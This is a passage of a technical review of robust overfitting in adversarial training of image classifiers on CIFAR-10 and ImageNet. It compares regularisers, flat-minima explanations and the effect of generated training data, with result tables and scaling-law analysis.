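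The researchers compared the method with ordinary label smoothing on a Wide ResNet trained for 110 epochs. They measured robustness with adaptive auto attack, a strong attack that adapts its starting points. Both methods used an average target of about 90% for the correct class. Uniform smoothing raised robust accuracy only from 51.8% to 52.0%, while smoothing by difficulty raised it to 54.0%, so the distribution of smoothing evidently matters more than the amount.

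In 200-epoch runs, smoothing by difficulty again reached 54.0% robust accuracy, compared with 53.5% for Chen and colleagues' combination of distillation and averaging and 52.8% for temporal ensembling. Adding weight averaging to smoothing raised robust accuracy to 55.9%. Adding smoothing to adversarial weight perturbation raised it by only about half a point, so those two methods probably prevent much of the same overfitting.

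These comparisons probably use best checkpoints, since the plain network scores 51.8% in them but 46.1% in the experiment that reports final accuracy. The comparisons show that smoothing by difficulty produces a more robust network, but not how much of the decline the smoothing prevents.

### Best and last checkpoints compared

The table shows results, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity attacks of 8/255. The last column compares the final model with the best checkpoint of the same study's baseline. That baseline is TRADES in the last two rows and plain adversarial training in the others.

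| Method | Network | Attack | Epochs | Best | Last | Last minus baseline's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | ResNet-18 | 20-step PGD | 200 | 52.8 | 44.4 | −8.4 |
| Weight perturbation | ResNet-18 | 20-step PGD | 200 | 55.4 | 54.7 | +1.9 |
| Plain | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 200 | 48.0 | 42.5 | −5.5 |
| Weight averaging | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 200 | 48.9 | 48.6 | +0.6 |
| Reweighting by block | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 200 | 48.9 | 49.0 | +0.9 |
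| Plain | Wide ResNet | AutoAttack | 200 | 51.8 | 46.8 | −5.0 |
| Weight averaging | Wide ResNet | AutoAttack | 200 | 53.4 | 52.3 | +0.5 |
| Reweighting by block | Wide ResNet | AutoAttack | 200 | 52.2 | 53.9 | +2.1 |
| Plain | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | – | 48.8 | 43.2 | −5.6 |
| Self-distilled labels | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | – | 50.4 | 47.2 | −1.6 |
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | – | 50.1 | 48.2 | −1.9 |
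| TRADES, self-distilled labels | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | – | 51.0 | 50.4 | +0.3 |

Weight perturbation, weight averaging and reweighting all end with higher robust accuracy than the best checkpoint of plain training. In one row, the last checkpoint is 1.7 points better than the "best" one, which is possible because the researchers picked the best checkpoint with PGD on a validation set and then measured it with AutoAttack on the test set.

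With plain adversarial training and self-distilled labels, robust accuracy still falls by 3.2 points, and the final model is less robust than an early-stopped plain network. With TRADES, the same labels leave a drop of only 0.6 points, and the last checkpoint is slightly more robust than the baseline's best. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues likewise found that the final model beat the baseline's best checkpoint with TRADES but not with plain adversarial training.

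The bilevel method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which gives the attack and the network different objectives, also finishes training with robustness close to its peak. Its last checkpoint is much more robust than the baselines' last checkpoints, but its best checkpoint is only about as robust as their best. This suggests that the method removes the need to choose a stopping time but doesn't make the network more robust than early stopping would.

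### Data augmentation

In the 2020 tests, neither cutout nor mixup on its own matched early stopping. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports that Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) got much better results by combining augmentation with weight averaging. They tried cutout, mixup and CutMix, and noted that averaging works well when robust accuracy holds steady from one training iteration to the next.

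This suggests why the combination works better than its parts. Augmentation makes the training images harder to memorise, so robustness declines less and the average contains fewer poor models. Averaging smooths fluctuations, which were large in the mixup runs of Rice and colleagues. A regulariser that fails on its own may therefore still help in combination. Wei and colleagues also list work by Li and Spratling (2023) among the augmentation-based remedies.

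### What flat minima can explain

Many of these methods lead to flatter regions of the loss. The 2020 study of weight perturbation measured flatness by moving a network's weights in random directions and recomputing the adversarial loss, with fresh perturbations of the images at each point. In plain adversarial training, the loss stayed flat until the best checkpoint at epoch 103, then became sharper as the generalisation gap grew. Across several training methods, those with flatter losses also had smaller gaps.

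A correlation of this kind can help predict which of two methods will have the smaller generalisation gap, but it cannot establish that flatness causes the improvement. The methods also differ in how closely the network fits its training images, and a network that fits them less closely may have both a flatter loss and a smaller gap. The correlation also concerns the generalisation gap, not the best-to-last drop.

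In the same study, the early-stopped network had the flattest loss of all the methods compared, but not the highest robust test accuracy. Its robust accuracy on the training images was only 60%, compared with 84% after 200 epochs of plain training, so a small gap between training and test accuracy was not enough to give it the best test result. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* concludes that flatness improves test robustness only if the network has also learned enough from the training set.

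Random weight perturbations had to be as large as the weights themselves to make the loss as flat as adversarial perturbations did with $\gamma$ = 0.005. Perturbations that large made training so difficult that robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Two networks can therefore have about equally flat losses and still differ greatly in robustness.

Flatness also has a theoretical argument in its favour. One standard bound limits the expected error of a network with random noise added to its weights to the training error, plus the average rise in error the noise causes, plus a term that depends on the amount of data. Adversarial weight perturbation reduces the worst rise within a small region, which the average rise cannot exceed. However, the bound is only an upper limit, and it applies to the noisy network.

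Stutz and colleagues object that the 2020 study judged flatness only from plots. It is therefore unclear whether the loss became flatter in the adversarial directions that the method uses. Xu and Zhang later measured lower curvature with weight perturbation, but their results with unlabelled images suggest that flatness is at most one of several ways to improve robustness.

### Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

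The gains from weight perturbation mostly hold up under AutoAttack, at least at the best checkpoint. On a Wide ResNet, weight perturbation raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.6% to 54.0% with plain adversarial training and from 53.1% to 56.2% with TRADES. In 2020, 56.2% was the highest accuracy on the AutoAttack leaderboard for training without additional data. By 2024, the model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which used generated images, had reached 74%. The 2020 study of weight perturbation did not report AutoAttack accuracy for its last checkpoints, so only its PGD results show that the decline nearly disappears. The AutoAttack figures for weight averaging, reweighting and self-distilled labels cover both the best and last checkpoints.

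Softer labels need particular care, because they can make gradients less useful to an attack without making the network more robust. On SVHN, smoothing by difficulty raised accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 76.5%. Under adaptive auto attack, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 42.0%, so the improvement was real but less than a third as large as under PGD. Chen and colleagues checked for the same problem, known as gradient masking, with transfer attacks, which compute the perturbations on one network and test them on another. They report that these tests ruled it out as the explanation.

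Weakening the training attack can reduce robustness even when accuracy under PGD barely changes. Pang and colleagues tested a method that stops some of the attacks on training images early. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to between 85.7% and 86.6%, and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by less than a percentage point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about 2 points or more.

Recent work on single-step training has also reached AutoAttack accuracies close to those of multi-step training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports 50.5% on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs without a collapse. On CIFAR-100, its method reached 27.2%, about a quarter of a point above the multi-step reference. These runs show that single-step training can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still do well against strong attacks, but they do not test how the method affects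 the slower decline.

### Too much regularisation

Limiting how well the network fits the training images is an easy way to keep the drop in robust accuracy small. Weight perturbation with $\gamma$ = 0.02 gave its flattest loss landscape and smallest generalisation gap, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Values of $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 0.005 improved robustness with both plain adversarial training and TRADES.

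Label smoothing has a similar limit. In Pang and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-18, moving 20% or 30% of the probability away from the original label raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.5% to 49.2%, but moving 40% removed most of that gain. When harder images were smoothed more, robust accuracy was highest when the hardest image kept 30% of the probability on its original label. Lowering this to 10% reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

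In both cases, moderate strengths also improve the best checkpoint, which early stopping alone cannot do. This improvement is the clearest sign that a regulariser has made the network better and not only slowed its training.

### Prevention or delay?

The 200-epoch runs are too short to show that a method prevents the decline permanently. With the usual schedule, robustness is unlikely to decline before the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. A method therefore has to prevent the decline for only about 100 epochs at a low learning rate, and the weights change slowly after the second cut.

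Even so, plain training loses 5 to 8 points of robust accuracy in those 100 epochs, while weight perturbation loses less than 1 on CIFAR-10. Even if weight perturbation only delays the decline, a delay that large would be useful in practice. But a loss of 0.7 points could be noise or the start of a slow decline, and the difference would be clear after 1,000 epochs.

A direct test would keep the regulariser, network and data the same and make the low-learning-rate phase several times longer. In the closest example, a 500-epoch run by Wang and colleagues, robustness kept improving, but the run used several regularisers at once, so it doesn't show which were necessary.

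## Does more training data allow much longer training?

Some adversarial training runs have lasted for thousands of epochs without harm, but they used far more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. In the best documented of them, robustness after 2,400 epochs was as high as at any earlier checkpoint. Extra images give the network more to learn from, but it also trains on each image less often, so it is not obvious which of these effects prevents robustness from declining.

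### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that training a robust classifier can require many more examples than training one that is merely accurate. Their main model has two classes, and each of an example's $d$ features is its class's average for that feature plus random noise. The noise is large enough that one feature reveals little about the class, but all $d$ together identify it.

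Suppose there are 10,000 features, each feature averages +1 or −1 within a class, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A simple linear classifier reverses the signs of the training examples from the second class, then uses the average of all the examples as its weights. Even with a single training example, this classifier gets more than 99.9% of new inputs right, because the noise mostly cancels in a sum over 10,000 features.

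An attack that moves every feature by up to 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the L1 norm of the weights. Noise in the weights doesn't cancel in that norm because the norm adds up absolute values. With one training example, the score for the correct class averages 10,000 and the attack lowers it by about 20,300, so robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging nine examples cuts the noise in the weights to a third, so the attack lowers the score by only about 7,800 and robust accuracy rises to about 99%.

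In general, the number of examples this classifier needs grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the robust error of any algorithm is close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. A regulariser is part of the learning algorithm, so this limit applies however good the regulariser is.

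The amount of data needed also depends on what the data look like. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs only one, since rounding removes any small perturbation. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why networks can reach about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white.

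On CIFAR-10, their network fitted the whole training set under attack, but its robust test accuracy was only 47%. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as they increased the number of training images. These results concern the generalisation gap and don't directly measure any decline during training.

More training data need not bring the performance of robust and ordinary models closer together. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* that, for some simple models, the difference between the robust and ordinary versions' errors on new data can grow with more training data before it shrinks.

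### Adding unlabelled photographs

The extra images do not need human labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into ordinary classification error and a part that measures how much predictions change under attack. Measuring the second part does not require knowing the correct class, so unlabelled images can help reduce it.

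Rice and colleagues tested this with 500,000 photographs from the TinyImages collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier. These photographs made up half of every training batch. The lowest robust error was 40.2%, compared with 46.7% when training on CIFAR-10 images alone.

The final error averaged 47.1%, an apparent drop in performance of 6.9 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five epochs. It kept swinging over a range of almost 10 points after the training error had levelled off. Because the smoothed curve was fairly flat, Rice and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, not robust overfitting. The method still did not make the final model reliable, so anyone using it would have to pick a good checkpoint. Weight averaging might have reduced the swings.

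### Very long runs with generated images

The clearest evidence that long training can be harmless comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps. For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model was trained only on that dataset's own training images and labels.

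They then trained a Wide ResNet with 36 million weights, using the TRADES loss. Every epoch had 50,000 images, so the extra data did not add training steps. In the runs with generated images, one image in five was an original. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent. They selected the best checkpoint using a PGD attack on 1,024 held-out training images.

| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Change |
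|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.57 | 44.89 | −9.68 |
| None | 800 | 88 | 53.13 | 44.58 | −8.55 |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.69 | 63.84 | +0.15 |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.66 | 65.63 | −0.03 |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 1,154 | 66.31 | 66.60 | +0.29 |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.14 | 67.10 | −0.04 |
| 20 million | 2,000 | 1,978 | 67.22 | 67.17 | −0.05 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.31 | 67.30 | −0.01 |

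Without generated images, the network lost almost 10 points in the 400-epoch run. With them, the best and last checkpoints were nearly equal at every length, and longer runs ended with higher accuracy. The gains were small after 1,600 epochs. In a similar setting, five repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the last two increases could be due to chance.

Each row is a separate run, with the learning-rate schedule stretched to fit the number of epochs. On a cosine curve, the rate is below a tenth of its starting value for the last fifth of training, which is about 490 epochs in the longest run. The 200-epoch runs with ordinary regularisers had only 100 epochs at such low rates, so the longest run is a much harder test.

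Wang and colleagues describe a single recipe for their CIFAR-10 runs, with label smoothing of 0.1 throughout. The runs without generated images therefore presumably used the same smoothing, weight decay of 0.0005 and weight averaging as the others. If so, that combination was clearly not enough to prevent overfitting on 50,000 images. The averaging may have covered too short a period to help. With a decay factor of 0.995 per update, the average mainly covers the last 200 updates, or about eight epochs in these runs, but the best checkpoint came hundreds of epochs before the end of training.

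The early peak is also surprising because other experiments link the decline to a low learning rate. At epoch 88 of 800, a cosine schedule starting at 0.2 is still above 0.19. Large batches may explain part of this, since increasing the batch size has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. These runs used 2,048 images per update and Rice and colleagues used 128, so a rate of 0.2 in these runs corresponds to about 0.0125 in theirs, close to their rate after the first cut. But a run with batches of 512, where the equivalent rate is 0.05, peaked at epoch 91, so batch size is probably not the whole explanation.

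### How often the network saw each image

Over 2,400 epochs, training used 120 million images, counting repeats. One in five was an original, so each of the 50,000 originals was used about 480 times, but each of the 20 million generated images only about 5 times.

The 2,000-epoch run with generated images used each original image about 400 times, as often as the 400-epoch run without generated images. The drop was 0.05 points in the 2,000-epoch run and 9.68 in the 400-epoch run. Repeating the originals is therefore not enough to cause the decline if most of the other training images are new or nearly new.

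Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images. These runs lasted 400 epochs with batches of 512, and 30% of the images were originals. The "views" column gives the total number of images shown divided by the number of different images available, original and generated.

| Generated images | Average views per image | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
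| None | 400 | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 200 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 133 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 80 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 36 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 19 | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | +0.15 |
| 50 million | 0.4 | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | −0.02 |

The drop shrinks steadily as the number of images grows, and disappears at 500,000. This pattern would be hard to explain if something in the training recipe other than the amount of data were preventing the drop. Beyond 500,000 images, accuracy rises only slowly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network being too small to make use of more data.

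In the first three rows, robustness peaked after the network had seen each image about 91, 86 and 91 times on average. With 200,000 generated images, the average had reached only 80 by the end of training, and robustness had barely begun to fall. These results suggest that more data may postpone the decline roughly in proportion to the number of images, although three peaks from one recipe are weak evidence.

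If that rule held for larger amounts, 500,000 generated images would be enough for about 1,000 epochs and 20 million for about 36,000. The longest run in the first table would have stopped far too early to show any harm. Training with 500,000 generated images for 2,000 epochs would take fairly little compute and would test whether the extra data prevent the decline or only delay it.

The linear model suggests that more data can either delay overfitting or prevent it, depending on the penalty. In the weak direction of the ridge example, the right penalty was 0.25. With 25 times as much data, the right penalty is 0.01, and with that penalty the error doesn't rise however long training lasts. Without any penalty, the extra data would move the best stopping time from about 4 to about 69, but the error would still double afterwards. The networks of Wang and colleagues had some weight decay, which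 may have become adequate once there were enough images.

### Is added data a form of regularisation?

In the ridge example, extra data reduce the need for a penalty and do not replace it. But with a fixed set of originals, generated images also act like a penalty. If a share $\rho$ of each batch is original, training minimises

$$\rho\,L_{\text{original}}+(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{generated}}$$

where each $L$ is the average adversarial loss on that group of images. The second term raises the loss of any network that fits the originals in a way that fails on similar pictures. Weight decay penalises large weights whether or not they do harm, while this term penalises bad predictions directly. It also stays active after the network has fitted the originals, unlike the penalty built into adversarial logistic regression.

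Whether this counts as regularisation depends on where the extra images come from. TinyImages photographs contain information that CIFAR-10 lacks, so adding them is using more data. A generator trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images adds no new observations. Wang and colleagues treat its output as a learned form of data augmentation, which fits the broad definition of regularisation. Long training can therefore be harmless even when no further real images are available.

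Generated images also seem to provide much of the benefit of ordinary augmentation. With a million generated images, none of five stronger augmentation schemes improved AutoAttack accuracy over simple shifting and mirroring. Label smoothing still raised accuracy slightly, from 62.8% to 63.4%. Most of the robustness remained without smoothing, so the images contributed more than the soft labels. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the long runs without weight decay or averaging, so it is unclear whether the data alone would be enough.

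Variety in the training images may matter more than their number. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of CIFAR-10 in which a few classes have most of the images. Random combinations of 14 transformations almost removed the decline and improved robustness, but nearly all of them failed to improve robustness when used alone.

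Yue and colleagues also found a misleading flat robustness curve in earlier work. The published code cut the learning rate tenfold at every epoch after the 60th, so the network practically stopped learning. With the schedule described in the earlier paper, robustness fell as usual. A flat curve is therefore evidence of adequate regularisation only if the learning rate is still high enough for the weights to change.

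### Where the benefit of a generator comes from

A generator can help even when it has seen only the same images as the classifier, probably partly because the two learn different things from them. A classifier has to predict one label per image, which it can do by memorising details, whereas a generator has to model the whole image, including how shapes, colours and backgrounds vary together. The classifier picks up some of this from the generator's samples, which combine these features in new ways. The generator's design also helps because it builds in assumptions about what images are like.

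Better generators help more. Researchers usually measure image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps the generator took for each of a million images:

| Generator steps | FID | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.5 | 57.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 62.8 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 63.4 |

Even the poor images from five steps gave a better result than the 54.4% of the best checkpoint trained without generated data. Training reached 63.4% with a million images from the new generator and 400 epochs, whereas an older generator had required 100 million images and 2,000 epochs. A good FID does not guarantee that generated images will help, because a generator that merely copied its training images would have an excellent score but add nothing to the training data.

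Some of the benefit could also come from how the images were selected. For the sets of a million CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier labelled most confidently. This removes ambiguous images, which may be the ones that do harm when a network memorises them. But they did not select images this way for the larger sets, which worked at least as well, so selection is not essential.

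On Tiny ImageNet, generated images helped more when the generator had learned from data outside the training set. A generator trained only on the Tiny ImageNet training images raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%, while one trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. The second gain is probably inflated, because Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet and the generator may have learned from some of the test images. Even so, the much smaller gain from the first generator suggests that generating more images from the same training set has limited benefit, particularly with only 500 images per class.

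### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

If a generator can supply fresh images without end, training need never repeat one. Bartoldson and colleagues studied this case on CIFAR-10 with more than 200 training runs. Their networks had between 6 million and 316 million weights and saw between 5 million and 100 million generated images, nearly all of them once. They fitted the test loss with a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the size of the model and the amount of data:

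$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The other symbols are fitted constants, and $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. In single-pass training, $D$ also measures the length of training, so the formula implies that longer training always lowers the loss, but by less and less as the loss approaches a floor. The formula cannot represent a loss that rises again, so its good fit to these runs is not independent evidence that the loss will never rise.

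Imperfect images raise the fitted floor, which was 0.56 for one good generator (FID 1.76) and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images. Endless training on generated images would therefore converge to a somewhat worse model than endless training on real ones, even without overfitting to particular images. With very poor images, more data stopped helping far sooner, and Bartoldson and colleagues needed a more complicated formula to describe this effect.

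Under the fitted law, model size and data should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, Wang and colleagues' largest network, with 267 million weights, was too big for its amount of training. It reached 70.7%, while a network with 79 million weights reached 71.6% with the same computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best model trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, which is equivalent to 10,000 CIFAR-10 epochs. The images came from CIFAR-10 and a pool of 300 million generated images. One in eight was an original, so each original was used about 1,250 times. The model reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another model, trained only on generated images with none repeated, reached 71.7%, so good robustness does not require the originals.

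The law predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation. To find out why, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled the best model. If people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without these images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

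The ceiling thus seems to come from the test rather than from training for too long. But the sample was only three people from one team, and the match with the scaling law could be partly luck. The ceiling is far out of reach in any case, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance this way would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed.

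### The best current results

The longest runs since then use vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained them on the original CIFAR-10 images and 50 million images generated by Wang and colleagues. They trained without early stopping and tested only the last checkpoint.

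| Network | Weights | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 85 million | 2,000 | 71.3 |
| Smaller transformer | 85 million | 6,000 | 72.5 |
| Larger transformer | 302 million | 2,000 | 72.2 |
| Larger transformer | 302 million | 10,000 | 75.0 |

Training the larger network for five times as long raised its final accuracy by almost 3 points. One in five training images was an original, so the network saw each original about 2,000 times and each generated image about 8 times. Without the earlier checkpoints, we can't measure how far accuracy fell from its best to the end of training, but the final weights from the longer run were still more accurate than those from the shorter one.

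These networks depend heavily on the generated images. In 1,000-epoch runs with the smaller transformer, Wu and colleagues measured 56.9% robust accuracy under PGD after training on original images alone. Accuracy was 62.6% when a tenth of the images were generated, 71.3% with half and 73.8% with nine tenths. With generated images alone it was 73.6%, so the originals again added very little.

As of July 2026, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that *VanillaBench* lists from the RobustBench leaderboard is 75.3%, from a Wide ResNet the same size as Bartoldson and colleagues' best. Progress has therefore been slow since 2024, as the scaling law predicted. The model's clean accuracy is 93.6%, about 6 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

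There is much less evidence from larger photographs. The 30 ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* have robust accuracies from about 26% to 64% at an epsilon of 4/255, but these figures do not show how robustness changed during training. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that the amount of computation required still limits adversarial training at this scale, and its own ImageNet experiments used three PGD steps instead of ten to save time. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, but most of these models were not adversarially trained, so it does not show whether more data would allow longer adversarial training.

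A large number of images does not by itself prevent the decline. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, more than twice the number that removed the decline over 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, yet Rice and colleagues' ImageNet models lost more than 20 points when training continued. ImageNet has only about 1,200 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10 before any generated images are added.
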